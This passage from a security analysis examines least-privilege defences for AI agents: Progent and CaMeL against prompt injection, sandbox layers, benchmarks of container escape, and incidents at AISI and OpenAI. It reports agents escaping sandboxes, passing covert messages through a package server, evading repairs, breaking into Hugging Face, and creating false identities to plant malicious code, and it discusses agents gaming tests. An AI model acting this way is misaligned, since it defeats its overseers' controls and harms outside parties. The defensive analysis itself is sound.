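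About two thirds of the code then ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws that could have given an intruder full control and concluded that the split would have contained all of them, including some discovered after they built it. The change barely slowed logins, which took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775.

The split left the flaws in place but reduced the damage each one could do. An intruder who took over the unprivileged process could still open network connections, use up the machine's resources or look for errors in the monitor. Provos and colleagues didn't count later attacks, so their analysis can't show whether intruders turned to the monitor instead.

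Memory protections have come closer to moving exploits elsewhere than to removing them. Some programming errors let attackers write data outside the memory meant for it. Attackers used these errors to insert their own instructions and make the program run them. System designers responded by marking data areas as non-executable, so the processor would not run instructions stored there. Attackers then strung together pieces of the program's existing code. When further defences restricted the order in which a program could run its code, some attackers instead altered data the program relied on, such as a record of a user's permissions.

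These protections made attacks harder and probably stopped some, but left the underlying error in place. Vander Stoep (2025) notes in *Rust in Android* that attackers can combine memory flaws to get past defences designed against them.

Google went further with Android, its phone operating system, by writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust from about 2019. These languages rule out most memory errors by design. Programmers left most of the old code in place. Google (2024) explains that this works because flaws are concentrated in new code and become rarer as code ages and people fix it. Vander Stoep estimates one memory flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines in the older languages.

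Google (2022) reports that memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, but the total number of flaws stayed at around 20 a month. The percentages Google published can be used to estimate how the number of other flaws changed.

| Year | Memory flaws | Share of all flaws | All flaws (implied) | Other flaws (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 293 | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 236 | about 151 |
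| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | about 150 | about 114 |

By 2022, reports of flaws other than memory flaws had roughly doubled. These are reports of programming mistakes, not exploits. The memory flaws didn't turn into other flaws, and the increase could reflect researchers looking harder for them or programmers writing more code of other kinds. If the reports were exploits, the displaced share would be about 0.6 by 2022 and 0.2 by 2024.

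The count also treats all flaws as equally serious. In 2022, memory flaws were 36% of the total but 86% of those with the highest severity rating, and Google reports that overall severity fell as the number of memory flaws fell. Vander Stoep reports that memory flaws were below 20% of the total by 2025. Google is cautious about crediting the whole decline to the change of language, since it also improved its testing and other protections. Still, the decline is good evidence that the restriction removed flaws of one class, and it acted on the error itself instead of on one way of exploiting it.

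### Progent and a policy for each task

An agent's permissions are harder to set than a login program's because the agent's job changes with every request. The agent needs to send email if the user asks it to write to a colleague, but not if the user wants a summary of unread messages. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. The policy names the tools the agent may call and sets conditions on their arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Ordinary software checks every call against the policy and blocks any that no rule allows.

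In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes adding the tools for this, which requires approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy model limits posts to that recipient. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
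4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.
5. The agent receives an explanation of the refusal, continues with the task and posts the summary.

A logic solver checks whether each policy update needs approval. Let A be the set of calls the current policy allows and A′ the set the proposed policy would allow. The update is a narrowing if A′ ⊆ A and needs no approval. Any other update counts as an expansion and does need it. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker has misled the policy model.

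Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, Slack and office work. The original version has 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The benchmark hides the attacker's instructions in text that the tools return, then measures how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often it achieves the attacker's goal. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the figures for completed tasks.

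| | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% | 79.4% | 54.0% |
| Progent, first policy only | 2.5% | – | – |
| Progent, all expansions approved | 1.0% | 76.3% | 61.3% |
| Progent, a person reviews policies | 0% | – | – |

With Progent, agents completed about 3 percentage points fewer tasks when nobody attacked. Under attack, they completed about 7 points more, presumably because agents that would have followed the attacker went back to the user's task.

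The 1.0% result doesn't depend on the solver's guarantee, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically. They chose this worst case to imitate a careless user. The low rate shows that the policy model usually wrote good policies, including when it had read the attacker's text. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have little to approve, but people who approve routine requests can miss a dangerous one.

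Shi and colleagues also attacked the policy model itself, which raised the success rate only slightly. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools for the task.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the privileges the task already requires. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, both of which tried to steer the agent to a different hotel that was also a legitimate choice. The exclusion is consistent with their stated aim, but it means the 1.0% doesn't cover the attacks that least privilege is worst at stopping.

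*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for ignoring attacks on the agent's written answers and for relying on correct policies. It also warns that hostile text could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver check in Progent's revised version addresses this loosening, provided someone reviews the updates that expand the agent's permissions.

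Later work supports the low attack rates. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with its own system, APC, and recorded no successful attacks against either. Under attack, agents with Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, about the same as with APC.

OpenSSH's monitor shuts down after an improper request, whereas Progent by default prompts the agent to try other tools or arguments. The agent's next attempt may then be another exploit, as with refusals in Claude Code. Progent can end the run instead, but that also stops any legitimate work the agent had left.

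### CaMeL and the flow of data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, which uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that carries out the plan:

1. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
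2. The interpreter runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from an email or web page, a second model, which has no access to tools, reads the text and extracts the value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives the email. But it might still change a value, such as the address the program sends a document to. The labels are meant to catch this. If the document is for the user's colleagues only, the policy can block the program from sending it to anyone else.

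Labelling data is an older idea than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that tracked the secrecy level of every input used to create a file and gave the file the highest of those levels. They called this kind of control "putting strings on information", because it still applies after a program has received the data. An ordinary read permission doesn't limit what the program does with a file's contents.

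*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This 7-point difference is larger than Progent's 3 points, but the two differences aren't directly comparable because the baselines also differ.

CaMeL can reduce performance much more in other settings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that groups of agents completed substantially fewer tasks when each agent used CaMeL separately, usually with a smaller further drop when CaMeL also covered the group as a whole. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

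Planning in advance is harder when an agent works through a computer screen, because the planner doesn't know what will appear. It has to write a branch for each possibility, such as a pop-up window that may or may not open. The plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as those for AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps were alternatives that a given run didn't use.

CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, which other researchers have criticised. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python has features that make a program's behaviour hard to determine before it runs, which weakens any guarantee about where data can go. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) proposes an alternative, TACIT, which uses a type system to track data and doesn't need separate planning and reading models. TACIT and CaMeL completed similar shares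 of AgentDojo tasks.

TACIT stopped every attack except one. The user had asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the recommendation. The AgentDojo benchmark counted the attack as successful because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. The policy allowed the agent to show reviews to the user, so TACIT's rules had worked as written. Whether this was harmful depends on whether the user was misled, which neither the policy nor the benchmark checked.

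### A wrong invoice within the limit

Suppose a company lets an agent pay one supplier up to $2,000 per invoice, into one bank account. An invoice arrives for $1,800, but the goods were never delivered. The agent pays it, and the tool, recipient and amount are all within its permission.

A Progent policy could enforce the limits on the recipient and the amount, but would let this payment through. CaMeL could record that the amount came from the invoice, and a policy could require a person to approve any payment based on an outside document. But honest invoices are outside documents too, so the company would have to have a person approve every invoice payment or accept wrong invoices along with correct ones.

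*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which designers can apply least privilege, from the tools an agent can see to the recipient and amount in a single call. The wrong invoice passes these checks because none of them covers the fact that makes it wrong. To catch it, the payment tool would have to compare the invoice with the company's order and delivery records. That would block the payment as long as the agent couldn't alter the records, but it would also block a valid payment whenever someone forgot to record a delivery.

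Singh and Srinivasa found a similar gap in a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. A hidden instruction told the agent to include a secret from one of its files. When the researchers cut off the agent's network access, no attack did any harm, but only 6 of 8 legitimate runs succeeded in one set and 12 of 24 in another. They then let a separate program deliver requests to the approved service. Legitimate uploads worked again, but so did the leaks, because the program checked where the data was going but not what it contained.

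The researchers next blocked any upload containing a complete line from a file of secrets. All the honest tasks still worked, but two attacks got through by sending a secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate test, a stricter rule that specified exactly what the upload could contain stopped both attacks but also rejected two honest reports because of their formatting. After the researchers made the rule ignore formatting differences, it accepted both reports and still stopped the attacks. That last test had only four runs, and all the experiments used a single model, so they show that these gaps exist but not how common they are.

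### How often misuse happens and how much it costs

The payment limit doesn't prevent a wrong invoice, but it caps the loss from one. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a year and, without the limit, 20 of them are wrong. Five go to strangers and average $30,000, and the other 15 are mistaken payments to the supplier that average $1,000. Once the company introduces the limit, the five attackers might give up or switch to fake supplier invoices for the full $2,000.

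| | No limit | Limit, attackers give up | Limit, attackers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to strangers | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong payments to the supplier | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| All wrong payments | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Total loss | $165,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |

If the attackers switch, there are as many wrong payments as before, so the displaced share is 1, but the loss falls by 85%, saving the company $140,000. A report that counted only successful attacks would show no benefit from the restriction. The attackers would also have less reason to switch, since the money would go to the supplier's real account and the company might recover it.

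The limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. Ten $1,800 invoices would each pass the check but cost $18,000 in total. A rule that examines one call at a time can't add up earlier payments, so the company would need a running total or a policy that withdraws the permission once the agent has paid.

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured separately how often an attacker misleads an agent and how often that leads to harm. Five small open-weight models read text containing an attacker's instructions while working on tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request once, then submitted that same request under broad permissions and under permissions limited to the task, so any difference in outcome had to come from the permissions.

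Of the models' 6,374 valid requests, 2,054 were for something outside the task. With broad permissions, 1,649 of these caused harm (8.9% to 37.8% of valid requests, depending on the model), while with limited permissions none did. The attacker misled the models equally often in both cases.

The zero is less surprising given that the experiment defined harm as carrying out a request outside the task's permissions, and the limited permissions refused exactly those requests. It would have counted paying the wrong invoice as safe if the task permitted payments. The result shows that the enforcement worked and didn't refuse any permitted request. It doesn't show how much harm is possible within the permissions, because the people who wrote the tasks had also written an accurate permission list for each task.

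Hagverdiyev also gave each model one more decision after a refusal. The share that continued safely ranged from 54% to 100%, and none of the new requests caused harm by the same definition. In a small test on AgentDojo, the attacker's goal succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none with limited ones. The agents completed the user's task in only 5 and 6 of those runs, respectively, so the test provides little evidence about how much the restriction interfered with legitimate work.

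### When the agent is gaming its own score

Nearly all of these tests cover attacks in which an outsider steers the agent. Shi and colleagues assume an honest user and an attacker who controls what the tools return. Singh and Srinivasa say their results don't apply to a model that deliberately works against its controls.

The enforcement and the limit on downsides both apply to gaming agents as well as steered ones. If a coding task doesn't require access to the grading program, a policy can withhold that access from either kind of agent. Likewise, the support agent that had only a ticket-closing tool couldn't delete the records.

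The attack rates don't carry over to gaming. An injected goal often has little to do with the user's task, such as forwarding an inbox when the user wanted a summary, so a task policy can easily leave out the tools the attack needs. A gaming agent is trying to complete the task, or appear to, and its exploits, such as hard-coding test answers, often need the same permissions as honest work. These exploits resemble the wrong invoice and the hotel attacks that Shi and colleagues left out, so Progent's 1.0% is probably far too optimistic for gaming.

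CaMeL assumes that its planner can be trusted and protects it from untrusted data. If the planner itself is trying to raise its score, it can write the exploit into the plan. Progent has a similar weakness if the model that writes the policy shares the agent's incentive to finish the task by any permitted means. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) uses a separate classifier to set permissions from the task description before the run starts. The agent can't influence them while it works, but they may still allow an exploit.

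Agents can also seek more access than they need without an attacker's help. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that choose tools with unnecessary privileges, and proposes training them to tolerate temporary failures and use higher privileges only as a last resort. This training could make misuse less frequent without ruling it out.

Limiting an agent's permissions helps less when the damage comes from a false result. An agent may need only permission to write a test report in order to fabricate one. If someone releases faulty software because of that report, the harm depends on what the software does and how many people use it.

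## Sandboxes and what remains reachable from inside

Task permissions limit the tool calls an agent can make, while a sandbox also limits the programs those calls start. How well a sandbox works depends on what it shares with the host (the computer it runs on) and what the designer leaves accessible so the agent can do its job.

### Layers of isolation

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. It needs to read the project's files, download a package, run tests and return the changed code.

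In the lightest form of isolation, the agent's programs run directly on the host, and the kernel (the part of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices) checks their requests against a set of rules. Apple's Seatbelt works this way on Macs. According to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026), the rules in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) allowed the agent to read any file but to write only to the project and temporary folders.

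A container gives programs their own view of the files, processes and network. It still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw or a carelessly granted permission can expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hostile agent inside one would have to break the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the machine, to reach the host (*SideKernel*, 2026). Many cloud providers run untrusted code in microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines.

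None of these layers necessarily limits where a program can connect. Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that an agent in a microVM with unrestricted internet access can send out anything it can read without leaving the virtual machine. Designers therefore add network limits, such as a list of approved sites.

| Layer | What it blocks | What stays shared or reachable |
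|---|---|---|
| Process rules | Whatever the rules forbid, such as writing outside the project | The kernel, and any file or service the rules leave open |
| Container | The host's other files and processes | The kernel, and any folders the designer connects |
| Virtual machine | Direct access to the host's kernel | The virtual machine monitor, and any folders the designer connects |
| Network limits | Connections to unapproved destinations | The approved services |

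Designers can combine these layers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers that a container alone is generally not a strong security boundary. The Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program doesn't need.

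### Why some channel stays open

Cutting off the network would stop the agent in the example from downloading its package. Other agents need the network to copy a repository, query a database or call a language model. Tuttle, who works on a commercial sandbox at the cloud company Vercel, recommends keeping each connection open only while the job needs it. For example, the agent could reach the package server during setup and lose that access before it runs any code it has written.

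Vercel's network filter runs on the host, where code inside the microVM can't alter it. The filter can also add a password or key to an approved request on its way out, so the agent never holds the credential and can't copy it. The agent can still use the credential in any request the filter approves, a limit that also applied to the payment tool and its $2,000 invoices.

Even a disconnected sandbox has to return a result. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The institute has warned that agents may one day use this link to attack Inspect.

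A sandbox can therefore fail in three ways. The barrier may have a flaw, a service the agent can reach may have a flaw, or a program outside the sandbox may run something the agent was allowed to write.

### Flaws in the barrier

In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers had used a flaw in the Linux kernel to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac. Linux developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June. Anthropic reportedly moved the agent to its cloud servers by default, but people who still ran it on their own computers remained exposed.

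Marchand and colleagues built the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can find and use such flaws. It has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness planted in a container or the software that manages it. The agent is told that it is in a container and must read a file on the machine outside, but it isn't told which weakness is present. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container still can't reach the researchers' systems.

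Each model made five attempts at each task. The first group could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the later group up to 100 million.

| Model | Token limit | Attempts that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |
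| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | at most 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |

The rates for the later group follow from the number of failed attempts. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because success also rose with the number of tokens. Some of the gaps within the first group reflect willingness to keep trying as well as skill, since GPT-5.2 stopped before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failures.

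Opus 4.5's escape rate varied widely with the type of weakness. Six tasks had simple configuration mistakes, such as a container with excessive privileges, and Opus 4.5 escaped in all 30 attempts at them, judging by the published totals. It escaped in 14 of 35 attempts at seven intermediate tasks, which mixed excessive permissions with known software flaws. It failed all 25 attempts at the five hardest tasks, each of which used a known flaw in the kernel or the container software.

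Mythos Preview, announced less than five months after Opus 4.5's release, solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, and the researchers attribute these crashes to the agent's own attacks. They count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention in practice and stop the agent from doing anything more.

These rates don't show how often agents escape from ordinary sandboxes. Marchand and colleagues planted a weakness in every task, told the agents to escape and ran no monitoring. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every escape in the first round used a flaw that was already public. A well-configured container with current software would have had none of the planted weaknesses.

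But the designers made mistakes. During the benchmark's development, models bypassed the planted weakness in four unintended ways. Two used default login details for the outer virtual machine, and the other two used a different kernel flaw from the one the task was about. The designers closed all four. They don't report whether models found the second login route only after the first was closed, which would make it a case of displacement.

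*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, a benchmark that checks a test environment for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access when it runs model-written code. SandboxEval comes closer to testing the sandbox itself than RedCode, which measures the agent's caution. RedCode has more than 4,000 cases that test whether agents will run or write risky code. Agents refused risky operating-system actions more readily than code with subtle bugs.

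### Flaws in a service the agent can reach

An agent may not need to break through a sandbox if it can get a service outside to act for it. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reports that the security company AIR found such a flaw in Vercel's sandbox, where an agent could use an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one. At the time, Vercel had no fix ready, and AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in 2026 also used an allowed service, a package server.

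OpenAI documented an earlier case in 2024, when it tested its o1 model on a security challenge. The designers had left a container-management service exposed by mistake. Marchand and colleagues recount that the model used it to start new containers and read protected files. The model was acting without human direction and used the service as a way to solve the challenge.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) extends this to a hypothetical agent that has to find flaws in a well-tested encryption library. If the test machine is an average Linux system, escaping the container and reading the answers may be easier than finding a subtle flaw in the library. The paper concludes that a test environment must be more secure than the software under test. The same reasoning applies in the four-policy example, where the agent cheats only if an exploit scores higher than the honest work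 it can do.

### Outside programs that run the agent's files

In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven findings about the coding agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity (Google's code editor with a built-in agent). Cohen and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the agent stays within its limits and writes a file in the project folder, which a program outside the sandbox then runs.

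Project folders contain many files of this kind. Editors read settings that specify how to build or test a project, and some of those settings can start programs. In one case, Cursor's Python extension ran a file from the project folder while looking for installed copies of Python. The sandbox let the agent change that file, but the extension ran outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

| Type of failure | Findings | Products | Response |
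|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings that can run code | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor fixed its three; Google downgraded the other |
| A denylist of forbidden operations with gaps | 1 | Antigravity | Google downgraded it |
| A list of safe commands that ignored arguments | 1 | Codex | OpenAI fixed it |
| A privileged background program within reach | 1 | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Three different answers |

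Only the four findings about project settings clearly involve a program outside the sandbox running the agent's files. The denylist was a weak barrier, the Codex flaw was the command-list error described earlier, and the background program was a service the agent could reach.

That background program was Docker Desktop, which runs containers and can access the user's files. Cursor rated the problem as severe and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that Codex wasn't supposed to behave this way and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because a user had to allow the connection explicitly. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

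Google downgraded both Antigravity findings because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google didn't patch either one. Pillar objects that developers open unfamiliar projects every day. Pillar sells a product that monitors these handovers, so it has an interest in making them look dangerous. But Cursor's and OpenAI's fixes confirm that at least five of the findings were real.

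Cohen and colleagues recommend running these helper programs under the same limits as the agent and requiring approval when an agent changes a setting that can start a program. The first measure covers a whole class of files, including ones nobody has thought to list.

These cases all assume an attacker, but an agent trying to game its grade could use the same kind of weakness. If a grading program runs outside the sandbox and loads code from the agent's folder, the agent can affect its grade by writing ordinary files. Running the grader in a separate sandbox would protect the host, but the agent's code could still interfere with the grade unless the designer kept the scoring separate from that code.

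### Open internet access in an AISI test

AISI's most serious incident so far happened without a sandbox failure. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted security challenges on two simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse.

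AISI counted an action as unsanctioned if it went beyond the scope of the test and affected the live internet. It found 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. It created false identities to persuade the project's maintainers to accept the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

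The agents were allowed to access the whole internet, though they were meant to do little more than download tools and solve the challenge. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that safety-trained models wouldn't need the instruction. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and disabled filters.

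The task's difficulty probably contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of scope. This fits the earlier evidence that models game more when they see no honest way to finish. However, AISI notes that agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The 10 runs aren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity, so Mythos 5's rate of 21% is a poor guide to how often it would do this elsewhere. AISI also can't yet tell whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

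### Ordinary faults or a moving target

These cases can be read as ordinary engineering faults. The benchmark's weaknesses were all known, and standard advice on configuration and updates covers them. Cursor fixed the faults Pillar reported. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of test, along with live monitoring and checks that each task has an intended solution.

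On the other reading, each repair leaves further channels open, and more capable agents will find them. Lisichkin, for example, studied Antigravity's denylist and then three products whose rules block everything by default. Those rules closed the route that had worked on Antigravity, but Lisichkin found another through Docker. As with the allowlist flaws, though, this is better evidence about attackers than about agents that game their tasks.

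In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was and why. They initially blocked all outside connections except a link to language models. The agent still identified AISI, inferred an employee's full name and used a list of more than a thousand model names to work out a timeline of the institute's research.

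The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. For example, when they hid AISI's internal addresses behind an intermediary, the agent bypassed it and identified AISI from the security certificates of outside services. This is displacement, but the researchers had asked the agent to look for this information and don't report how often each route worked, so we can't tell from the experiment what share of exploits moved elsewhere.

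A hypothetical example shows why the number of channels matters. Suppose a sandbox has ten open channels, each with an independent 5% chance of having a flaw that the agent can use. An agent that tries all of them has a 40% chance of getting out. Fully securing one channel lowers this only to 37%, while removing seven lowers it to 14%. If each channel instead has a 20% chance of having a flaw that a more capable agent can use, that agent's chance of getting out is 89% with ten channels and 49% with three.

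Sandboxing an agent seems to remove some exploits and move others elsewhere. Each flaw has a known kind of repair, but fixing flaws one at a time helps little when many channels out of the sandbox are open. Closing or combining channels helps more. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent's virtual machine a second one that handles all of its network and storage traffic. Designers could then concentrate on securing one channel, although a flaw in the second machine would affect everything that passes through it.

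The calculation also assumes that the agent tries every channel, which most agents have no reason to do. In the AISI incident, agents with open internet access stayed within scope in 112 of 122 runs. AISI says that none of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, though agents often explore such environments to see what they can reach. They may have had no need to break out because they could already reach the whole internet.

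## The OpenAI package-server incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They got out through a package server, an internal machine that supplied software so that agents wouldn't have to download it from the internet. OpenAI had repaired the server only days earlier, because agents had been misusing it since May. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

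### Notes on the package server

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container. Some tasks allowed filtered web access and others allowed none, but many agents still had to install software. So OpenAI connected the containers to its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package server, and gave the agents a shared credential for it. The agents could connect only to this server, which could fetch packages from the internet.

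On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files stored online. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it a task it couldn't do properly. The agent tried to get the files through the package server. It failed, but its attempt left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. By 13 May, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own.

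The agents writing these notes used the credential OpenAI had given them and exploited no vulnerability. Leaving notes was permitted but not intended. This is displacement in a loose sense, because an agent that couldn't download a file instead used an allowed service in an unintended way.

By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the server that let them reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. This was a breach because it defeated the rule that kept them offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed both the message board and some of the disallowed internet access in late May.

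The agents could also write elsewhere. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May.

### The July repair

On 26 June, agents used another flaw to gain administrator control of the package server. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. The agents' traffic continued until the server became unavailable late on 4 July.

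OpenAI investigated the outage and found that agents had administrator control. On 5 July it took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July it brought a rebuilt server online, removed the shared credential for new jobs, blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the requests agents could make. The rebuild also unintentionally erased the message board. The people leading the response didn't yet know that the board existed or why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

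Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. But just after midnight on 8 July, agents got through it to the internet again, using what OpenAI describes as a separate and previously unknown vulnerability. That afternoon agents also started leaving messages again, this time in the names of directories instead of as text in files. According to METR, the minimal permissions needed to install packages also let agents create directories.

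| What agents regained | Before the repair | After the repair | Time since the rebuild | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to other agents | Text in files | Directory names | 63 hours | Displacement |
| Internet access | A flaw in the server | Another flaw | 47 hours | Breach |
| Administrator control of the server | A flaw in the server | Another flaw | 7 days | Breach |

The times come from OpenAI's list of events and include more than a day in which the cybersecurity tests were paused.

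The two types call for different fixes. A developer can patch a flaw, and OpenAI reported the flaws it found to the server's maker. Sending messages through directory names didn't require a flaw. As METR notes, the server wasn't designed to stop its users from communicating, so agents might pass messages through any feature that let one create something another could see. Giving each agent its own server would have closed that channel more reliably than blocking one way of writing to the server.

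On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got around this restriction by going through the package server, which it was allowed to use and which had internet access.

Neither OpenAI nor METR says how many agents used the message board before the repair, so nobody can calculate from their reports what share of them moved to other routes. The order of events does show that the old routes stopped working and that agents replaced them, which is uncertain in many older accounts of closed loopholes.

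### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym after the repair. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

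The attack began on 10 July, when an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset, where people had exposed them by accident. It shared them on the board, and agents then combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's software. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, took full control of at least one machine and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of others. They also downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

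Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's systems led investigators to discover that agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. During the clean-up, they disabled 311 areas of the package server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

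OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on new data linking the agents to more outside websites than OpenAI had described in detail.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

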